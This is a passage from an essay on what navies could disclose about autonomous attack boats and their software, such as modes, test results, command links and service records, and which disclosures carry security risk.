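- Which of the seven jobs the software does in each mode, and which modes the navy allows in service.
- How many runs the testers attempted, including failures and cancellations, and how often a person had to step in.
- What else was on the water, and what the testers had told the software about the target beforehand.
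- Whether the operator of an attack boat had video and a working command link until impact.
- What one approval covered, how long it lasted, and what happened to it when the link failed.
- How many boats the navy has accepted, after which trials, and whether they run the software that passed.
- How many hours the boats have spent in service, with the traffic and weather they met.

Publishing the list of jobs would do a navy the least harm. The statement "A person aims and fires the gun" gives an enemy almost nothing to exploit, and it would have prevented most of readers' confusion over Beehive. Publishing test totals is nearly as harmless if the navy leaves out the conditions in which the boat did badly, although those matter most to a fisherman.

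The two items about the link are more sensitive, because they could help an enemy decide when to jam a boat. Legislators or auditors with security clearance could examine the full results and publish a short conclusion. Outsiders would have to trust these examiners, but the examiners would have no commercial interest in the boats.

Service records are the hardest evidence to fake for long, because many people see patrol boats leave harbour. If a navy claimed thousands of hours for boats that rarely sailed, sailors would soon contradict it. But outsiders cannot observe a software mode that has not been used, so a government can report every hour at sea truthfully without revealing that its boats have a separate mode for war.
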